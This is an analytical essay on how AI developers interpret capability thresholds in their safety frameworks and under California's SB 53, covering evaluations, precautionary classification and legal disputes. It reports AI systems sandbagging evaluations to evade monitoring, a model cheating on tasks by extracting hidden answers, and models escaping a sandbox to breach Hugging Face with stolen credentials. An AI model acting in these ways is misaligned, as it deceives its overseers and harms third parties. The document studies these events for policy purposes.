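A developer deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold for known biological weapons first needs a threat model, which is an account of who would cause the harm, with what resources and by what route. A student working alone and a team with a rented laboratory need different kinds of help, and the AI model might provide only one kind. If the framework doesn't describe the attacker, the developer's staff choose one, and their choice can determine the result before they run any tests.

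Testers use exam questions, planning exercises or laboratory work on harmless organisms as substitutes for the weapon itself. Companies are fairly free to choose among these. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay, says that the framework hardly discusses its tests. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in its own policy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the policy's safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic considered the replacement tasks a better assessment, and they may have been, but nobody outside the company could have predicted them from the policy.

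Elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance, can change a score more than the choice of test. A model that solves a problem in 20 percent of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can see at once which attempt worked, as a hacker usually can, and less relevant in biology, where a failed attempt may take weeks. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had not used repeated attempts or had not let the model reason in writing before answering, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave five of the 12 companies no marks for explaining how they would match the effort of a real attacker.

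A model may also deliberately underperform in evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) on GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This makes a low score weaker evidence of low capability, though it doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted.

Scoring involves further choices, such as whether to give a model credit for partial progress and how to treat answers it obtained by cheating. A cut-off then determines whether the score means that the model has crossed the threshold. Few frameworks contain a cut-off, so staff must either set one internally or rely on an expert to interpret the score without one. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective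 than we would like".

Two months later, readers pointed out that this threshold was also ambiguous. Anthropic had described AI that could compress two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling the growth of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. The company amended the text to specify capabilities, but testers still have to estimate how much of any year's progress is due to AI.

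Developers usually make the final decision themselves. At OpenAI, staff send a report on a model's capabilities to a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the leadership, though the leaders may decide without the group. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. Under the Anthropic policy that the study graded, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports.

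The people who apply a threshold may not be the ones who wrote it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the framework belonged to a preparedness team that OpenAI dissolved in July 2026. That team may have agreed on what a phrase such as "many hardened systems" meant, but its successors would have to work that out from the text and from earlier decisions.

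### A laboratory trial and the word "significant"

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best LLMs of the time, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They ran the models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

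Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of the three core tasks as their main measure. Four people in the LLM group succeeded (5.2 percent), against five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result was therefore compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

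After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that someone with an LLM was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis when they had already seen some of the results, it deserves less weight than the main result, though it uses more of the data.

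Suppose a framework applied to any model that gives novices "significant uplift". If "significant" means statistically significant, these models did not qualify, and the main result fell far short of the usual standard of proof. But a trial this small could easily miss an important effect. By a rough calculation, if LLMs had doubled a success rate of 6.6 percent, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. A developer that wanted a negative result could get one by recruiting few people and giving them a very hard task.

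"Significant" might instead refer to the size of the effect. For the three core tasks together, the statistical model's best estimate was a ratio of 1.32, which would raise a success rate of 6.6 percent to about 8.7 percent, or about two more successes for every hundred people who try. Whether that increase is large depends on how many people would try and what each success could lead to, so the evaluators have to consult the threat model again.

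A cautious regulator might ask whether the trial rules out significant uplift. The answer depends on how large an uplift counts as significant. If a doubling counts, the trial does not rule it out, because the interval for a typical task extends beyond a doubling. If only a tripling counts, the same interval makes significant uplift unlikely. On this reading, a small trial works against the developer because its wide interval leaves more possibilities open, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger one. If a framework used "significant" without choosing among these readings, the developer could pick one after seeing the data.

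Participants with LLMs were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, so a threshold based on partial progress would be easier to meet than one based on finished work. The trial also tested people as much as models. Participants had trouble getting correct genetic sequences out of the LLMs, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. More capable models or more practised users could do better, so a negative verdict from mid-2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

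### One model with three scores

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had trouble scoring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

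METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours.

An invented example shows how the same behaviour can produce such different results. A model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40 percent of the time and its horizon is below 40 hours. The success rate rises to 70 percent if cheating counts as success, and to 57 percent (four in seven) if the tasks it cheated on are left out. Both of these rates put the horizon above 40 hours.

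A framework might set its threshold for automated AI research at more than 40 hours, about one working week. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol crossed it would then depend on how the testers treat cheating and how sure the framework requires them to be.

| Treatment of cheating | METR's estimate (95% interval) | Is the best estimate above 40 hours? | Is the whole interval above 40 hours? | Is 40 hours or more ruled out? |
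|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | No | No | Borderline: the interval ends at 40 |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Yes | No | No |
| Success | Over 270 hours (no interval given) | Yes | Unknown | No |

How evaluators treat cheating should depend on the threshold's purpose. If the threshold is the ability to do a week of research, counting a stolen answer as a success would be wrong, because the model has not shown that ability. But counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. For a cybersecurity threshold, breaking into the test could itself be evidence of the capability.

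METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable use of evidence, but it made the verdict depend on expert judgement and the developer's own data. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, but said it had not changed its conclusions at OpenAI's request.

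### Classifying a model before the evidence is complete

When tests don't settle whether a model belongs at a given level, a developer can apply that level's safeguards anyway, which is called precautionary classification. OpenAI did this in February 2026 when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, which led to a dispute about what OpenAI's commitments required. The classification of GPT-6 Astra later that year shows the process from first suspicion to final decision.

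On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. By 18 August, OpenAI was using slightly stronger wording, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet it, and the company released the model two days later.

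*Path to Astra* presented strong evidence but no cut-off. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

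One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI did not explain why they were enough. Its summary also replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which could allow for some human help. OpenAI seems to have read its threshold broadly, even though this meant more work and delay for the company. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in the same weeks, but OpenAI gave the same two conditions for Critical in its statements of 7 August and 1 September, so the verdict did not depend on new wording.

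The case for precaution is that releasing a Critical model without safeguards could cost far more than adding safeguards to a model that doesn't need them. Suppose, with invented figures, that unnecessary safeguards would cost $200 million and that releasing a Critical model without them would cause $20 billion in damage. If p is the probability that the model is Critical, precaution is worthwhile when p × 20 billion exceeds (1 − p) × 200 million, or when p is above about 1 percent. Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer that waits for proof may have a dangerous model on its own computers for weeks with too little protection.

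By the same calculation, the rule's main drawback is that a developer following it strictly would soon put nearly every new model at the top level, because testers could rarely be 99 percent sure that a leading model was below a threshold. Outsiders could then no longer tell from the label whether a company had found a dangerous capability or had merely failed to rule one out. A regulator comparing two "High" models, or a researcher tracking how fast capabilities grow, would need to know which. A company could also take public credit for caution without saying whether its model had crossed the threshold.

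This justifies publishing the state of the evidence alongside the level, but not waiting for proof before adding safeguards. OpenAI described its evidence fairly well with Astra, using "cannot rule out", "may meet" and "meets" to show readers how far the assessment had got. Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Opus 4.6. It maintained that the model was below the threshold for automating AI research, but published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work, so that it would not have to rely solely on its judgement about the threshold. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company had found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

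Even a settled classification doesn't determine whether a company will release a model. OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical classification because it judged the safeguards sufficient, though it planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

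## When a developer disputes the meaning of its own commitment

A company can accept that its model has reached a threshold and still deny that a particular duty follows. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. A watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of omitting safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. California's SB 53 had taken effect five weeks earlier, so the dispute was also a possible first test of whether the state could hold a developer to its own commitments.

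California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the main duty in SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. In July 2025 the bill required developers only to write, implement and publish the framework, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators added "comply with" later. A developer could claim to have implemented a framework once it had set up the procedures and appointed the staff. Under a duty to comply, each departure from the text is a possible violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million.

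Because developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

### The clause and its two readings

The Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's duties in a table, with separate columns for thresholds, risks and safeguards. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes the instruction to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Internal deployment means use by the company's own staff, for example to write its code. The worry is that a model skilled at hacking could attack the systems that confine and monitor it.

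The risks column's explanation of this worry begins with the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". The safeguards column does not mention autonomy, and the parties disagreed about whether the phrase in the risks column limits the duty in the safeguards column.

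In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that readers might think every internal deployment of a High model needed the safeguards. It said the "intended meaning" was that they were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this explicit in future versions. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so on its reading the clause did not require the safeguards for that model.

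The Midas Project read the clause without that condition. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a later account for the group, Gallagher argues that the High classification alone should have triggered the safeguards.

| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for the duty | High in cybersecurity; large-scale internal deployment | The same two, plus long-range autonomy |
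| Effect of showing that a model lacks autonomy | Helps OpenAI fulfil the duty | Removes the duty |
| Effect of having no good test of autonomy | OpenAI must show safety in some other way | OpenAI owes nothing until it finds evidence of autonomy |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI owed the safeguards | OpenAI did not owe them |

OpenAI could instead have argued that classifying GPT-5.3-Codex as High was a voluntary precaution that created no duties. The framework imposes duties on models that "reach" High, and OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule this out. The model was the first to pass all three of the company's hacking tests, but OpenAI regarded those passes as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. However, its system card describes the classification as "activating the associated safeguards", and chief executive Sam Altman announced "our first model that hits 'high'"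 on the framework, according to Fortune (2026). The defence would also have made precautionary classification nearly worthless, because a company could claim credit for caution without accepting any of the obligations.

### Which reading is better

Lawyers usually begin with the plain text, which favours the Midas Project. The safeguards column makes the duty conditional only on large-scale internal deployment. A drafter who wanted a second condition could have written it there. The entry directly above, on misuse by customers, also states its own condition, "for external deployment". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critical essay on the 2025 version, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers this kind of safeguard before anyone had a stake in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

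OpenAI has a textual argument too. The heading of the safeguards column describes its contents as "risk-specific" guidelines, and under the framework, staff are to choose safeguards by first identifying how a risk could arise in a particular deployment. If the risk cannot arise without autonomy, staff following that procedure would choose no safeguards for a model that lacks it. This reading is reasonable for a guideline but fits poorly with the word "require".

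The structure of the document counts more heavily against OpenAI. An appendix lists several claims the company can make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI can support with evaluations of long-range autonomy. If a lack of autonomy removed the duty, OpenAI would never need to use it to fulfil the duty, and the entry would have no purpose. Courts generally prefer a reading that gives every part of a text some effect.

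A separate table in the framework raises a similar problem. One of its possible responses to long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High in any category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity clause would then apply only to models that might already need such a report. This argument is weaker, because a report is not a safeguard and the table lists only "potential" responses. Clauses also often overlap in documents that several people have drafted.

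The appendix also shows that the Midas Project's reading left OpenAI several ways to comply. OpenAI could have demonstrated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, but it admitted in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for this and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Effective monitoring was another option, but OpenAI reviewed the model's actions in internal use only afterwards, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. It could still have relied on restricted permissions or on evidence that the model followed instructions, but it made no complete case for either in the system card.

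The clause's purpose supports OpenAI's position better than its wording does. A model that can find a flaw in its confinement but loses track of its plan after an hour is unlikely to sabotage a research programme, so strict safeguards against it would be expensive and prevent little. But a rule written for this purpose also has to work while autonomy is hard to measure. If safeguards are required only after someone finds evidence of autonomy, the first convincing evidence may be an incident they were meant to prevent.

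The evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex was mixed. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage cyberattack. But OpenAI's own attack simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Since OpenAI had not set a threshold for long-range autonomy, none of these results could prove whether the model had reached it.

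The definitions also overlap. A model can be High in cybersecurity if it can automate an entire attack against a reasonably well-defended target. Such a model would come close to having long-range autonomy, since the framework's own example of that is a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate such an attack, yet it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy. This is not strictly a contradiction, because a model can also be High by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, which may take less independence. But OpenAI did not apply the same caution to its uncertainty about autonomy as it did to its uncertainty about hacking.

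If the clause's text, structure and purpose supported both readings equally, a court might choose the one less favourable to the clause's author. This rule comes from contract law, where judges apply it mainly to insurance policies and standard forms that the customer could not negotiate. The reasons for it apply fairly well to a safety framework, since OpenAI chose the words and had almost ten months to correct them, and a rule that favoured the author would reward loose drafting. However, a framework is not a contract, and a company facing a penalty can argue that the law must give fair notice of what it punishes. That principle mainly protects people from unclear rules that someone else wrote, so OpenAI has a weaker claim to it than most defendants.

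The Midas Project's reading is therefore the better one, although OpenAI's is not absurd. OpenAI's account of what it intended is weak evidence, because the company gave it after the clause had become inconvenient. Drafts or messages from early 2025 would be stronger evidence, but the note cites none. OpenAI also had no established practice to point to, since it had never before treated a model as High in cybersecurity.

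Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, objected that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed them or changing them before the release. After reading the documents, he wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, two other critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. A spokesperson added that the model had completed the full testing process, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the proxy results on autonomy. This answered the claim that nobody had checked for autonomy, but it did not explain why the safeguards column didn't mention autonomy.

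### What SB 53 gives the developer

OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework first. As the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) explains, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The statute allows a developer to weaken its framework as well as strengthen it, and no official has to approve the change.

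Suppose OpenAI had added "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column on 4 February and released GPT-5.3-Codex the next day. It would have had until 6 March to publish the new text and its reasons. For up to a month, outsiders might have judged the model by a framework that the company no longer used. A regulator might argue that a developer must comply with the version on its website, so an unpublished change has no effect. But the 30-day provision does not specify which version applies before the change is published.

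In the system card note, OpenAI left the framework's text unchanged and promised a clearer version later, so the note was not an amendment of this kind. OpenAI therefore had to argue that the old text already contained the condition. If it did, the note only explained the framework and the 30-day rule did not apply; if not, OpenAI departed from the text without changing it. This gives developers a legal reason to call a change a clarification, and a clarification also attracts less criticism. An open amendment would have been legally easy but embarrassing, since OpenAI would have announced a narrower safeguard just before releasing its most capable hacking model.

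SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments exempted statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so a materially false or misleading statement is still a violation if it was sincere but unreasonable.

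The exception applies only to statements, not to the separate duty to comply with the framework, so a prosecutor could bring two claims over GPT-5.3-Codex. The first claim would be that OpenAI misled the public when it wrote that it was activating the associated safeguards. OpenAI would have a good answer, because the same document disclosed its reading of the clause and the weakness of its monitoring. The second would be that OpenAI did not comply with its framework. An honest mistake about the clause would be no defence to that claim, though it might persuade a court to impose a smaller penalty.

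Only the California Attorney General can bring either claim. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. Neither Gallagher's account nor Nolan's reporting, both later, mentions any action by the office over GPT-5.3-Codex. Without a ruling, OpenAI's reading has prevailed in practice, although nobody with legal authority has publicly accepted it.

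The argument returned in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reportedly acted on their own for days. Johnston argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). The old ambiguity does not matter for these models, because both readings require safeguards once a model has long-range autonomy. The only remaining question is whether OpenAI had put them in place. The incident does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had been autonomous in February, because the models involved were newer.

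Johnston also found a new ambiguity in the Critical threshold, which requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". The phrase could mean that the model must succeed at every level, including the most severe flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system. It could also mean that flaws of any severity count. He thought a plain reading put the models at Critical but acknowledged that OpenAI could dispute it. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold, and referred instead to an ongoing review.

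Nolan's February article described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding in California, but in July she called the framework a voluntary commitment. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI chose its commitments and SB 53 now requires it to keep them.

### Other ways out of a commitment

Replacing "High" with a number would not necessarily have prevented the dispute. In August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The score clearly exceeded the limit, so the disagreement was about which models the rule covered. Gallagher argues that losing control of a coding model may be more dangerous, because such models often act as agents. A conversational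 test of honesty may still be a poor measure of a coding tool, but xAI could have written an exception for coding models into its framework before the release.

Google also relied on an argument about scope. Its framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that it had also carried out further evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Comparing the two scores somewhat exaggerates the effect of the update,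 because Deep Think uses more computation on each answer. But the promise depends on performance, so it does not matter much which model Deep Think ran on.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not provide the safeguards that a threshold required. It openly removed that promise in version 3.0, published in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the promise had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

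Karnofsky's account is also relevant to OpenAI's dispute. When crossing a threshold would be very expensive, a company has a reason to find that its model is below it. If the tests make that finding hard to defend, the company has a reason to interpret the resulting duty narrowly. Anthropic reduced this pressure by removing the duty. Readers could see which promise had ended and criticise the company for ending it, which is harder to do when the meaning of a promise shifts without a change in wording.

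Openly changing a commitment is more honest than reinterpreting it, but it does not necessarily protect the public better. OpenAI's narrow reading preserved the duty for autonomous models, so Johnston could still invoke it in July, while Anthropic's promise to pause no longer exists.

California law may not have applied to Anthropic's change. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the statute. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If she is right, the detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy were not legally binding, and Anthropic could remove the pause without owing California a justification, although its staff explained the decision publicly.

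SB 53 requires a developer to comply with whatever commitments it writes, so a precise promise increases its legal risk far more than a vague one. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that a law that prescribes little suits AI, which changes too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. He may be right about legislators, but his argument doesn't explain why developers would make specific promises.

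### What counts as a reportable incident

SB 53 also requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. In that breach, an AI model attacked another company without being instructed to, which is close to what many supporters of the law feared. It did not qualify because of the law's definition of the term, which legislators narrowed between July and September 2025.

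| Trigger | Bill in July 2025 | Enacted law | Did the Hugging Face breach meet the enacted wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights (a model's parameters) | Any unauthorised access, modification or removal | Only if death or bodily injury results | No, as nobody reported a death or injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Same trigger, with a revised definition of catastrophic risk | No, as nobody reported harm on that scale |
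| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury | No, for the same reason as the first trigger |
| Deception of the developer | Deceptive techniques that subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit them | The same, but only if they also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

The change to the third trigger probably mattered most. Under the July wording, a loss of control that damaged another company's property was reportable, and Hugging Face could have pointed to its stolen credentials and the cost of its response. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the amendments as limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". That is accurate for the first trigger, but the third already required harm, and legislators removed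 harm to property from what counted.

According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the breach because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Both reasons simplify the fourth trigger. That trigger does not require anyone to have suffered harm, and it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deceptive subversion of the developer's own controls. OpenAI's test measured how well its models could hack, and KQED itself points out that nobody had told them to leave the test environment or break into another company.

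A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply. OpenAI would still have two good replies. First, the models escaped by exploiting a software flaw, which may not count as a "deceptive technique". A burglar who breaks a lock defeats the owner's security without deceiving the owner. The stolen credentials look more like deception, but the models used them against Hugging Face, while the statute refers to techniques "against the frontier developer". Second, OpenAI could deny that the incident demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk, though this would be harder to defend because it had called the incident "unprecedented". The breach probably fell outside the trigger because of the word "deceptive", which is a weaker reason than KQED's account implies.

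The developer makes this judgement first. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the Office of Emergency Services may review their reports, but outsiders rarely know what happened inside a company's test environment. Even a proper report would not have reached the public, because the statute exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The office will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year from 2027.

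Other laws have used wider triggers. New York's original RAISE Act covered certain events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred. One of them was a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The Hugging Face breach would easily fit that description, but New York dropped the provision when it adopted California's definitions. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, so whether the breach qualified under that part would depend on how serious the damage to Hugging Face was.

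A trigger based on injury is easy to apply, but it excludes near misses, which are often the best warning of a later disaster. Aviation regulators collect reports of near-collisions for this reason. A trigger based on increased risk includes near misses but depends on the developer's opinion of whether an event demonstrates that risk. If legislators removed the risk requirement and counted every unrequested action, developers would have to report a coding agent that deleted the wrong file, and officials would struggle to find the important cases. Restoring property damage as a trigger, perhaps above a fixed sum, would have covered many attacks on other companies with much less dispute, but it would still have missed an escape that a developer stopped before it caused a loss.

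State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it a strong law but that the work was not finished. Officials elsewhere turned to older statutes. Iowa Attorney General (2026) announced in August that a coalition of 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that it could conduct them safely. The coalition did not include California, New York or Illinois, the three states with frontier AI statutes. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition argued that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, among others. Those claims did not depend on whether the breach was a "critical safety incident".

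## Who has the last word: courts, agencies and the executive

OpenAI and the Midas Project could keep disagreeing about one column of a table because nobody had to choose between their readings. A court can make that choice, but only after someone entitled to sue does so. An agency may decide earlier if the legislature gave it the power to define the term. In June 2026, the United States government stopped two of Anthropic's models without applying any definition of a dangerous capability.

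### Striking down a law as too vague

A developer facing a penalty in the United States can argue that the statute is void for vagueness, meaning too unclear to guide people's behaviour or prevent arbitrary enforcement. Judges derive this doctrine from the constitutional guarantee of due process. A court that accepts the argument strikes down the provision instead of interpreting it.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that resembles those in AI statutes. The clause lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another", wording that is not obviously vaguer than SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk". But the Court objected mainly because judges had to ignore what the defendant had done and estimate the risk of an imaginary, typical version of the crime. It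 did not question laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. A prosecutor enforcing SB 53 would refer to a particular model with its own test results and safeguards. The developer could answer that a court would still have to imagine what unknown users might do later, but the same is true of most laws on dangerous products.

Courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil and economic rules than in criminal ones. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a village's licence requirement for selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, reasoning that a business can study the rules before it acts and ask officials to clarify them, and that imprecision does less harm when the penalty is civil. This reasoning fits a large AI developer even better than a village shop, because SB 53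 imposes its framework duty only on large companies and the penalty is monetary.

In the same decision, the Court called for a stricter test when a law threatens free speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that developing and using AI involves a great deal of expression that the First Amendment protects. If a judge applied this argument to the duty to publish a safety framework, a vagueness claim would be more likely to succeed. Such a claim would still not help OpenAI much in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the unclear words were in its own framework, not in the statute.

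### When an agency defines the term

In most disputes over a federal statute, the parties accept that the law is valid and argue about whose reading should prevail. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the words mean, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

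*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a law on the energy efficiency of "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule that treated motors of up to 3 horsepower as small. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to qualify. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today a court would probably adopt whichever reading was more faithful to the statute.

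"Significantly" is at least as vague as "small". Suppose Congress passes a law on models that "significantly help" novices build weapons, and tells the Department of Commerce to enforce it. Commerce then issues a rule that a 50 percent increase in novices' success counts as significant. A company whose model produces a 60 percent increase could ask a judge to hold that only a doubling counts, and the judge would not have to accept the department's figure.

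The company's position would be much weaker if Congress had written "as the Secretary shall define by regulation", because *Loper Bright* still lets an agency define a term when Congress expressly directs it to. The company would then have to show that Commerce had exceeded its authority or acted unreasonably, not just make a good case for a different number.

Express delegation has limits too. An agency with authority only to update a compute threshold may be unable to respond when some other factor becomes a better sign of danger. A very broad authority could conflict with the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not hand its legislative power to an agency. The doctrine is not much of an obstacle at present, since the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both in 1935. But Justice Neil Gorsuch has proposed requiring Congress to make all the relevant policy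 decisions and leave agencies only the details. Under that test, a court might hold that Congress itself has to decide how much help is "significant".

*Loper Bright* governs how federal courts read federal statutes, while state courts follow their own rules. The states with frontier AI laws have delegated little rulemaking power to agencies. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that Illinois gave no agency explicit power to make rules under its statute, while New York gave some to its Department of Financial Services. In California, a judge would probably give the first binding interpretation of "material risk" in a case brought by the Attorney General.

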